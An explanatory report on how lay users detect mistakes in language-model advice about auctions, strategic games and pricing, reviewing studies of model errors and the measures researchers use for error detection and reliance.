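# How Lay Users Detect Errors in Language-Model Advice on Strategic and Economic Reasoning

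## What counts as an error in strategic or economic advice?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent answers to almost any question. People with no training in economics now ask them how much to bid at an auction, how to open a salary negotiation, what price to put on a product and where to invest. Some of the answers are wrong, and the person asking often cannot work out the right one independently. A lay user, in this report, is someone who has no training in the subject of the question and cannot readily solve it alone. Only a few experiments test whether lay users notice bad advice on games and economic questions. Much of the evidence comes from logic, probability, science and moral problems, and some of it concerns algorithms other than language models.

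A wrong bid is harder to define than a wrong sum, because how well a bid does depends on what other bidders do and on what the bidder wants. A few ideas from game theory make the definition precise enough to measure errors with.

### Games, payoffs and best responses

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns every outcome a number according to how good it is for that player. In the stag hunt, two hunters lose sight of each other, and each must choose between hunting the stag and hunting a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 2. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, while one who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does.

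A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the stag hunt, it is to hunt whatever the partner hunts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others', so the stag hunt has two, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. A hunter who does not know what the partner will do can compare expected values, which are the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the partner hunts the stag with probability 0.8, the expected value of hunting the stag is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and that of hunting a hare is 1. If that probability is below one half, hunting a hare is better.

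In some games, a player can choose well without guessing what the others will do. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or betray the other. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both betray, they get 1 each. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Betraying gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). This makes it a dominant strategy, an action that does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do. When a player has a dominant strategy, a researcher can mark advice to that player right or wrong without knowing anything about the other players.

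### A bid of 50 for an item worth 60

In a second-price auction, every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lay user values an item at 60 and asks a model what to bid, and the model recommends 50 "to leave a profit". This advice is a mistake, although it sounds prudent. If the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, the user loses an item they could have bought for less than 60. Otherwise, bidding 50 instead of 60 makes no difference to whether the user wins or what they pay.

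| Highest rival bid | Result of bidding 60 | Result of bidding 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50, say 30 | Wins, pays 30, gains 30 | Wins, pays 30, gains 30 |
| Between 50 and 60, say 55 | Wins, pays 55, gains 5 | Loses, gains nothing |
| Above 60, say 80 | Loses, gains nothing | Loses, gains nothing |

Bidding 60 never does worse than bidding 50, and in the middle row it does better. Bidding above 60 can lose money. A user who bids 70 against a rival at 65 wins and pays 65, which is 5 more than the item is worth to her. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a lecture note, gives the general proof. Write v for the user's value and p for the highest rival bid. Winning is worth v − p. A bid of v wins when that is positive and loses when it is negative, and no other bid can improve on either result, so bidding one's value is dominant. The argument requires that the user knows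 what the item is worth to her and that rivals hold no information that would change her mind about it. It doesn't depend on her attitude to risk, so a cautious user and a gambler should both bid 60.

The advice would make sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid and a bid of 60 could never earn her anything. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook formula for that format, in which the equilibrium bid with n bidders is (n − 1)/n of one's value, if values are spread evenly upwards from zero. For six bidders and a value of 60, that is exactly 50. The advice is wrong only because the payment rule is different, so a user who overlooked the rule could not detect the error from the wording. The example is plausible, because when Shah and colleagues had five models bid for themselves, most of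 those that missed the right second-price bid went too low. GPT-5-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, did bid at value.

An ascending auction makes the right answer easier to see than a sealed-bid auction that allocates the item and sets the price by the same rule. As the price climbs, each bidder decides only whether to stay in or drop out. A sealed bid of 50 on an item worth 60 to the bidder amounts to dropping out at 50, which few people would do in an ascending auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested both formats with four older models as bidders and item values of up to 49. The model with the largest errors, Gemma 3 27B, bid an average of 5.3 below value in the sealed format and 0.3 below in the ascending one.

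### Why experience hides the mistake

A user who tests bad advice by following it may usually see no harm. Suppose an item is worth 60 to her, and she is advised to bid 50 in a second-price auction against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The advice hurts her only when the rival bids between 50 and 60, which happens in one auction in ten. She then misses an average gain of 5, so her average loss over all auctions is 0.5, and she earns 17.5 per auction instead of 18. The loss grows faster than the error, since bidding s below her value loses s²/200 on average. A bid of 40 would lose her 2 per auction, four times as much as a bid of 50.

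Profit per item won is misleading here, because a user earns 35 per item by following the bad advice and 30 by following the good advice. A user who looks at the profit on each purchase will conclude that the model was right, since every win left her at least 10, as predicted.

She learns little more from the auctions she loses. With one rival, the winner pays the user's own bid of 50, so if the auctioneer announces only the price, she cannot tell a rival bid of 55 from one of 95. A bid of 60 would have won only one in five of the auctions she lost. Comparing her average earnings from bids of 50 and 60 would not help much either, because she would need roughly 13,000 auctions with each bid before a gap of 0.5 reached twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for telling a difference from luck.

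Bidders with long experience still make mistakes. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011), in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, ran sealed-bid second-price auctions on the internet with people who had traded heavily on eBay and had no adviser. Novices in earlier laboratory experiments had tended to overbid. The eBay traders had no such bias, but they still tended not to bid their values. People learn less from ordinary outcomes than from an experimenter who announces the right answer after each round.

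### When the theory is right and the advice is poor

In the guessing game, which economists also call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to the target, two-thirds of the average, wins. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has reason to guess higher. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning brings it down to 0. Each further step assumes that all the other players have taken the previous one.

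In a beauty contest, where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, real players usually stop reasoning before they reach the equilibrium. Economists sort players into levels. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) lists the resulting guesses and places people most often at level 1 or 2. Random play averages 50, so level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players 22.2 and level-3 players 14.8. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), Wang, Ahmed and colleagues had 72 students at the University of Virginia propose a number and explain it to a teammate. The proposals averaged 36.56, almost the same as the 36.73 Rosemarie Nagel found in 1995, and only three of the 72 students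 identified the equilibrium.

Suppose a lay user enters such a contest with a large group and asks a model for help. The model derives the equilibrium correctly and recommends 0. If the group averages 36, the winning guess is 24, so the user misses by 24 and loses to anyone who guessed a number between 0 and 48.

The number of players also matters. With only two, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a dominant strategy and the model's advice would be correct. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) explains that with three or more, the best choice depends on what a player believes about the others. The study's 72 students, who played in groups of three for a £3 prize, adjusted their choices to their opponents. They chose 29 on average against fellow students and 23 when told that their two opponents were ChatGPT and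 Claude.

More capable models may be more prone to this kind of bad advice. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models guess lower, and that past some size they reason towards the equilibrium rather than how people actually play. However, the study tested models as players, not advisers, and a model may well recommend a better number if the user mentions that the opponents are forty colleagues at an office party.

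### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

An answer error is a wrong recommendation or final answer. A reasoning error is a step in the argument that is false, missing or inconsistent, whether or not the final answer is right. "Bid 50 to leave a profit" contains both, because it treats the bid as if it were the price.

Errors in the answer and errors in the reasoning can also occur separately. A model that recommended 60 "because you should always bid what a thing is worth to you" would give the right bid for a bad reason, and a user who followed that rule in a first-price auction would earn nothing. The guess of 0 is harder to classify. It correctly answers "what is the equilibrium?" but is an answer error if the user asked "what should I write down?" Each step of the derivation is valid, but it leaves out the question of who else is playing, so a user who checked the argument step by step would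 find no mistake.

Barak and Costa-Gomes print two examples, which ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 produced in February 2024 when asked to play the three-player game. Both models chose 50. Claude 2 first worked out that even if everyone wrote 100 the target would be only about 67, and then settled on 50 as a reasonable guess at two-thirds of the average, which would require an average of 75. ChatGPT 3.5 aimed at the average instead of two-thirds of it, and attributed its choice to a strategy "known as the 'centipede game'", which is a different game. Both models are long out of date, but their errors are still useful examples because a reader needs different things to catch each one. A lay user with a calculator could find the fault in Claude 2's answer, but she wouldn't know what the centipede game is.

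A model can give better answers without giving better reasons, and the reverse, so a user can't reliably judge one by the other. Zhu and colleagues had their bidding models write a short plan before each bid and scored the plans for signs of strategic understanding. Spelling out the possible outcomes in the prompt roughly halved the models' departures from truthful bidding, without a matching improvement in the plans. Other prompts changed what the plans said without improving the bids. The plans were brief, with a median of 68 words, and the scoring picked up only certain verbal signs, so the result is weak evidence of what the models computed. But users usually have only the written argument to judge the advice by.

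### Why such errors are hard to check

Strategic advice is harder to check than arithmetic, partly because payoffs depend on what other people do. In a stag hunt, "hunt the stag" is good advice if the partner will turn up more than half the time and bad advice otherwise, but neither the user nor the model can observe the partner's intentions. When a game has several equilibria, as the stag hunt does, the concept of equilibrium no longer gives an obvious answer about what to do, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A user and a model that disagree about whether to hunt the stag may therefore use the same logic and differ only in their estimates of how likely the partner is to turn up.

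Good choices can also turn out badly. If a hunter's partner is reliable eight times in ten, hunting stag is clearly the right choice, but one day in five she gets nothing when a hare would have fed her. The auction user who correctly bids 60 still loses four auctions in ten. A user who judges a model's advice by its results will sometimes reject good advice, and may keep following bad advice for years.

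Whether advice is wrong also depends on the user's preferences. Payoffs in game theory stand for the player's own evaluation of an outcome, which may include guilt as well as money. Suppose both players in the prisoners' dilemma would feel guilt worth 2 points at betraying a partner who cooperated. The payoff for doing so falls from 3 to 1, which gives the game exactly the same payoffs as the stag hunt. Betrayal is no longer dominant, so "betray, whatever the other does" is now an error, even though the monetary payoffs are unchanged. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the goal in advance; Shah and colleagues gave every bidder a value and told it to maximise expected profit. A person who asks how much of her savings to put into shares has goals and fears that the model may have no information about, and advice that is wrong for her may suit a neighbour with the same bank balance.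 A misread rule, an arithmetic mistake, or a recommendation that defeats the user's stated aim would be an error for either of them.

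## What mistakes do language models make on these questions?

A model's mistakes are easy to count on economics exam problems, because each problem states everyone's goals and has one right answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 language models on the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark, a set of sixty graduate-level microeconomics exam problems on topics such as monopoly pricing, price ceilings, bargaining and signalling. The errors were the models' own, not planted by an experimenter, and no human users read the answers.

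Akimitsu also wrote a second version of each problem, adding a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The passage is typically 37 words in a problem of about 226. The models answered each version five times with the request "Provide a complete explanation" and five times without it. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked most of the 45,402 usable responses against a worked solution. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with Grok's marks on 97.6% of a sample.

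The models answered 58.7% of the unaltered problems correctly. The best model got 83.4% right and the weakest 27.4%. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy almost as much as it did for the others. They fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, while models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%.

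The newest models tested include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max, which had the highest accuracy across all versions (79%). All the models were on sale by mid-2026, and later ones may do better. Akimitsu ran every model in its default mode without tools. Extended thinking was therefore off for the Claude models, and users who switch it on may get better answers. Most lay users also ask easier questions than these.

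### A coherent argument for the wrong price

Lay users are likely to include irrelevant details in their questions because they often don't know which ones matter. For example, the owner of a coffee stand might ask a model what to charge. At a price of p dollars she sells 120 − 20p cups a day, each cup costs her 1 dollar to make, and she mentions that her rent is 100 dollars a day. The rent is the same whatever she charges, so it should not affect the price. Her best price is 3.50 dollars, at which she sells 50 cups a day and earns 125 dollars before rent and 25 after it.

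A model might instead spread the rent over 50 cups, add 2 dollars to the cost of each, and recommend a price of 4.50. That would be the best price if a cup really cost 3 dollars, but she would sell only 30 cups and keep 5 dollars a day instead of 25. The arithmetic is correct at every step, and "make sure each cup covers its share of the rent" sounds like good business sense.

Akimitsu's data show how common such answers are. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the grader also judged whether the reasoning matched the worked solution and whether the response was coherent, Akimitsu's term for a final answer that follows from the reasoning shown.

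| Share of responses | Unaltered problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Right answer, explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning, explanation requested | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Coherent, explanation requested | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage cut right answers by 13 points and correct reasoning by 12, but coherence by only about 1, which could be chance.

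A reader who accepted every coherent answer and rejected the rest would accept many wrong ones. With the passage, 84.6% of responses were coherent but only 49.1% were right, so at least 35.5% were coherent and wrong. This reader would therefore accept more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and more than 40% of the answers she accepted would be wrong. Even on the unaltered problems, that share would be more than a quarter. A lay reader would probably do worse, because she would lack the worked solution that Grok 4.3 had and would miss some of the incoherent answers.

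Asking the same question again would not help a user much. Over five attempts at a problem, the models changed their final answer between 0.6 and 0.7 times on average, with or without the passage. Asking the model how hard the problem is would not help either. The passage reduced accuracy most, from 66.6% to 49.0%, in the quarter of cases that the models rated easiest. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not make the passage less harmful. GPT-5.5 often returned only a single word or number despite the request, which left no reasoning for a user to check.

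### Misjudging the other players

An exam problem usually specifies how everyone will behave, but in a real game the model has to predict it. In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, 2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash play the beauty contest, in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The prompt described their opponents, who were the groups of people from classic experiments. The models generally played closer to the equilibrium of 0 than the people in those experiments had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models predict more sophisticated play by their opponents than human players do.

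A model can somewhat overestimate how strategically people reason and still give useful advice, because the winning number is below the average guess. In the earlier example, where the group averages 36 and the winning guess is 24, a model that guessed 20 would come closer than the average player. A low guess would do worse than the average player's only if it were below 12.

The models made a clearer mistake in the two-player version, where none of the five identified 0 as the dominant strategy. A lay user may well miss that strategy too. In an earlier experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of people attending economics and psychology conferences chose 0.

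A model can understand the rules of a game and still predict people badly. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) asked six models, all now old, about the rules of the beauty contest and two related games before having them play. All six answered correctly, and they also gave the right response when told what the other players would choose in the beauty contest. When the models had to predict the other players themselves, the three standard models generally reasoned less deeply than human players, while the three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0) often matched or exceeded human depth.

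Users can't correct for these mistakes by assuming that models always overestimate people, because earlier models erred in the opposite direction in one of the games Kader and Lee used. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found that people typically request 17, whereas GPT-4 and most of the other advanced models of early 2024 requested 20 or 19. Against someone who requests 17, the best request is 16, which earns 36 shekels, while the models' requests would earn only 20 or 19.

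The models could reproduce the instructions of classic games that test the same skill, but not the instructions of this game, so Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier successes came from memorization. GPT-4's answers also changed with the language of the question, and it reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. A model's skill at textbook games is therefore weak evidence that it can help a user plan an unusual negotiation.

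Models can also recommend a strategy that is too simple. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. A prudent-sounding even split of about 11 trips per state loses by five states to four against the human entry that won the first two tournaments (4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13).

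Humans took all the top ten places in both tournaments that included models, even when there were as many model entries as human ones. Dagaev and colleagues describe the models' entries as simpler and more stereotyped than the humans'. But most of the human entrants had a background in science, technology or economics, so they weren't lay users. Their success shows that better strategies were available, but an untrained person might not have thought of one.

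### Advice that contradicts its own reasoning

Some mistakes should be visible even to a reader who knows little about the game, because the model's recommendation contradicts its own reasoning. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found several such contradictions when models played poker. For example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, correctly wrote that a three and a ten made a weak hand and that it should fold, but then it raised.

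Other mistakes in the same study are hard to spot without knowledge of poker. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Its reason for folding was sensible but rested on a false premise. A lay user could catch this with an online odds calculator, but she would first have to suspect a mistake.

To see how common each fault was, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models on a scale of 0 to 2. In a simplified form of poker, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 for getting the facts of the game right but 1.53 for acting in line with its reasoning. The strongest model, o4-mini, scored 1.56 and 1.85. As in the economics problems, the models' conclusions mostly followed from their arguments, even when the arguments were bad. The samples were small and the models are old, but when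 Dai and colleagues had eight models play against programs designed to approximate equilibrium play, all eight lost chips.

A model may also fail to use its own prediction of what an opponent will do. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose between them with fixed probabilities. The prompt included the payoffs and the history of play. The researchers estimated each model's prediction of the opponent from its internal activity with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool. In about 95% of games, the best response to that prediction would have earned more than the model's actual play. The models also failed to make full use of the predictions they gave when asked directly.

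The models' errors came partly from a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best they were much less reliable. Swapping the labels showed that the bias followed the letter rather than the option's position in the list. In the example game that Sobotka and colleagues print, a player who chose A because of this bias would earn at least 3.5 points less than by choosing B, whatever the opponent did.

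A user could check for this kind of mistake with simple arithmetic. She could ask the model how likely the other side is to take each action, use those probabilities to calculate the average payoff of each of her own actions, and see whether the recommended one has the highest. She would still be relying on the model's prediction, but she would catch advice that didn't fit it. The models in this experiment had to answer with a single letter and couldn't work through the problem in writing, so the results apply best to users who demand a one-word answer. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between prediction and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

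### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers can count errors only if they know the right answers, and in strategic games even specialists can get these wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected the first release of their benchmark. In one of its games, each player privately draws a value from 1 to 6 and either claims that value or bluffs by claiming a higher one. The opponent may challenge the claim, gaining 4 points for catching a bluff and losing 2 for a false accusation. A challenger therefore breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff, since 1/3 × 4 = 2/3 × 2.

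The first release gave 0.340 as the equilibrium rate of bluffing, but that figure came from payoffs that differed from those in the game the models played. Solving the actual game gave an equilibrium in which a player with a value of 3 or less bluffs two-thirds of the time. A model that bluffed in 34% of those cases would have matched the old target while bluffing about half as often as it should in the new equilibrium. Even the corrected rate is not always good advice, because a player who knows that an opponent never challenges should bluff more.

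A limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, and the software recorded fixed moves in their place, so the models did not make some of the choices in the data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found a bug that had reversed a result about wording. In the corrected data, describing the game differently left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 0.59 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.08 to at least 0.65.

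An error like the one in the bluffing target would distort a study of lay users, because it would cause a person who rightly rejected the model's advice to be counted as raising a false alarm. Akimitsu's economics problems are less likely to contain such errors, since each has a single answer and a worked solution. But on the hardest unaltered problem, the models gave the listed answer in only 0.3% of attempts, which may mean that the problem is very hard or that the listed answer is wrong. Outsiders can't easily check, because Akimitsu releases the problems only on request to keep them out of new models' training data.

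## How is error detection measured?

Even with a reliable answer key, researchers have to infer from what users say or do whether they have noticed a mistake, and the result depends on the method. In some experiments, people flag errors in the reasoning, and in others they judge whether the final answer is right. A third design lets people revise their own first answer after seeing the advice, and a fourth records whether they check the advice or just follow it.

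### Asking for a verdict

The most direct method, used in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is to ask people "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Each of 800 participants answered this question after reading one argument by a language model about whether the situation in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in many of the arguments by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

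When readers are asked whether a piece of advice contains an error, those who say yes may have found the planted error or objected to a correct sentence. Both count as successes unless the researcher asks them to point to the mistake. Being asked also makes readers aware that there may be an error, so they probably read more critically than they would outside the study.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) instead asked high-school graduates to judge whether each of the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems was correct. The errors were the model's own. This design can't detect whether a user notices bad reasoning behind a right answer, and someone who guesses at random will be right about half the time. Users who already know the solution don't need to examine the model's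 argument, so Palod and colleagues first asked participants whether they could solve each problem.

### Hits and false alarms

A user who calls every answer wrong will catch every error, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Park and colleagues' readers flagged 15.5% of the arguments that had no planted error, which suggests that some of their hits came from general suspicion. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well a judge can distinguish a signal from noise and how readily she reports a signal (*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, 2025). Here the signal is a wrong answer or, in a study of reasoning errors, a flawed argument.

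Suppose two groups each judge 100 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Group A flags 30 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. Group B flags 20 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers | 30/50 = 60% | 20/50 = 40% |
| False alarm rate | right answers flagged ÷ all right answers | 20/50 = 40% | 5/50 = 10% |
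| Sensitivity (d′) | z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) | 0.25 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.51 | −0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.03 |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 20/50 = 40% | 30/75 = 40% |

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means a user flags right answers as often as wrong ones. Group A catches more errors, but Group B is better at telling wrong answers from right ones. At its current sensitivity, Group B would catch about 78% of the wrong answers if it flagged 40% of the right ones, as Group A does.

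False trust, Palod and colleagues' main measure, doesn't distinguish the two groups. Each group accepts wrong answers two-thirds as often as right ones, so the same share of the answers it accepts is wrong. A user needs this number to judge how far to rely on her own approval, but it doesn't measure how many errors she caught.

The formula for d′ assumes that users' impressions of wrong and right answers follow bell curves of equal width. An alternative, A′, used in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, avoids that assumption. It ranks the groups in the same order as d′ (0.67 for A and 0.77 for B).

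Small samples cause more trouble, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it for a task in which participants tried to spot AI teammates. With this correction, a participant who judged four wrong and four right answers perfectly would score 2.56, but one miss and one false alarm would reduce her score to 1.05. Individual scores from an experiment as short as Palod and colleagues' would therefore be very rough.

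The meaning of a "hit" also depends on the paper. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting right advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. The value of d′ would be the same if a hit were rejecting wrong advice and a false alarm were rejecting right advice. But a 90% hit rate in this paper means that users accepted 90% of the right advice, and doesn't measure how many errors they caught. The paper also counts only cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed.

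### Noticing an error and correcting it

Users can detect an error without correcting it. For example, a bidder who values an item at 60 may sense that the advice to bid 50 in a second-price auction is wrong, but then bid 70, when her best bid is 60. On a question with four options, a user who detected every wrong answer but guessed among the other three options would have a hit rate of 100% and correct only a third of the errors on average. Users also sometimes ignore the advice and solve the problem themselves, without noticing that the model was wrong.

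Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure correction with two rates. The agreement rate is the share of the model's right answers that the user adopts. The recovery rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the user replaces with the right one. Participants solved visual puzzles or logic questions from the American law-school entrance test, with advice from language models and, in some of the puzzle conditions, from an image-analysis network. The study used errors that these systems made themselves.

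A user's accuracy is the model's share of right answers times the agreement rate, plus its share of wrong answers times the recovery rate. If a model is right 60% of the time, a user who adopts every answer scores 60%. A user with an agreement rate of 80% and a recovery rate of 30% also scores 60%, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a user checks the model's answers or copies them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that accuracy was still the most widely used objective measure, reported in 16 of them.

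Other pooled scores have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people took advice from an AI system that used more than one kind of data. Adding explanations raised an overall score for "appropriate reliance" by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

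### Revising a first answer

Agreement and recovery rates still don't show whether the advice changed the user's answer, because she may have reached the same answer alone. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a framework for "appropriate reliance", which it defines as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A user may spot an error but not act on it, for instance because she doesn't dare to contradict a system that seems more skilled than she is.

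Some earlier experiments counted how often people followed wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures, one for right advice and one for wrong, that also account for what the user thought beforehand. The user answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. The measures include only cases where either the user's first answer or the advice is right, but not both, because in these cases the choice of which to follow affects whether the final answer is right.

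The paper describes an AI that gives right advice on ten questions and wrong advice on ten others. A person's first answers are right on ten of the twenty questions, and the AI's advice is also right on eight of those ten. Suppose this person ignores the advice and never changes an answer.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | right advice adopted ÷ all right advice | 8/10 = 80% |
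| Recovery rate | wrong advice replaced with the right answer ÷ all wrong advice | 2/10 = 20% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 0/2 = 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 2/2 = 100% |

Her agreement rate suggests that she follows good advice most of the time, but the last two rows show that she never follows it when it would help her. If a change to the advice raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance, it has only made people more compliant. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when both measures are better than random choice would produce.

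Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (20 of 22) used this two-step procedure at least once. It can miss errors that lay users detect, because relative self-reliance covers only questions that the user first answered correctly, and lay users often can't do that. Suppose the owner of the coffee stand guesses a price of 3 dollars, the model recommends 4.50, and she rejects that and works out the best price, 3.50. She has caught and corrected an error, but her case falls outside the framework because her first answer was also wrong. The problem doesn't arise in Schemmer and colleagues' own illustration, where people used advice from a simple text classifier to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, because there were only two possible answers and rejecting the wrong one left the right one.

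Having to commit to a first answer may also change how people treat the advice, and many users ask a chatbot before they have formed a view. *Beyond AI advice* describes a method that avoids this by comparing people who get advice with a separate group who don't. If 40% of the unadvised group answer correctly and 70% of those given correct advice do, the advice has produced 30 of the possible 60 points of improvement, so the researchers infer that people accepted it half the time.

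When the answer is a number, such as a price or a bid, researchers often use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A bidder who first thinks of 60, is told 50 and settles on 52 puts a weight of (52 − 60) ÷ (50 − 60) = 0.8 on the advice. The formula is undefined when the advice matches her first answer. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the measure ignores whether the advice is right. A weight of 0.8 would be good if her first bid had been bad and the model had corrected it, but in this example her first bid was correct and the advice made it worse.

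Guo et al. (2024) object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance is binary and does not separate two failures. A user may misjudge how likely the model is to be right, or judge this correctly but use a poor rule for deciding when to follow it. The researcher may also have misunderstood what the user wants. For example, someone who thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong may sensibly follow it if checking would take all afternoon. A binary score also treats all errors as equally serious. At the coffee stand, it would count a price of $3.45, which costs the owner 5 cents a day, the same as a price of $4.50, which costs her $20 a day.

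### Suspecting, checking and following

A user's final decision shows little about how they reached it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, separates three things that experiments often fail to distinguish. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, though a user may do this and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. The review focuses on AI advisers that organisations offer through their own channels, such as an airline's chatbot, but most of its evidence comes from other settings, including search, quizzes and medical questions.

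The auction bidder could stop at any of these points. She might doubt the advice to bid 50 but not check it. She might look up the auction rules, read that the winner pays the second-highest bid and fail to see why that matters. Or she might understand why it matters and still bid 50 because the model sounded sure. A researcher who recorded only her bid would treat all three cases alike. By the review's classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism.

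Researchers can observe checking by recording what people do. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues planted false information in a language model's responses and logged 77 people using the model for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. People who relied heavily on the model tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading of the task, and some people accepted false information after visibly hesitating. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, people could either use a model's answer to a trivia question or look up the answer themselves.

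Logs can also be a misleading measure of error detection. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tracked students on a game-theory course who used a language model for their assignments. When the model made a mistake of its own on an easy question, students often ended up with the right answer, but mostly after the model had also given it in a later response, so some may never have noticed the mistake. Logs also don't record the checks that users do in their heads.

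### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a model is easier than using any of these designs, but it measures something different. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even if the ratings predicted this perfectly, they wouldn't show whether the advice people followed was correct.

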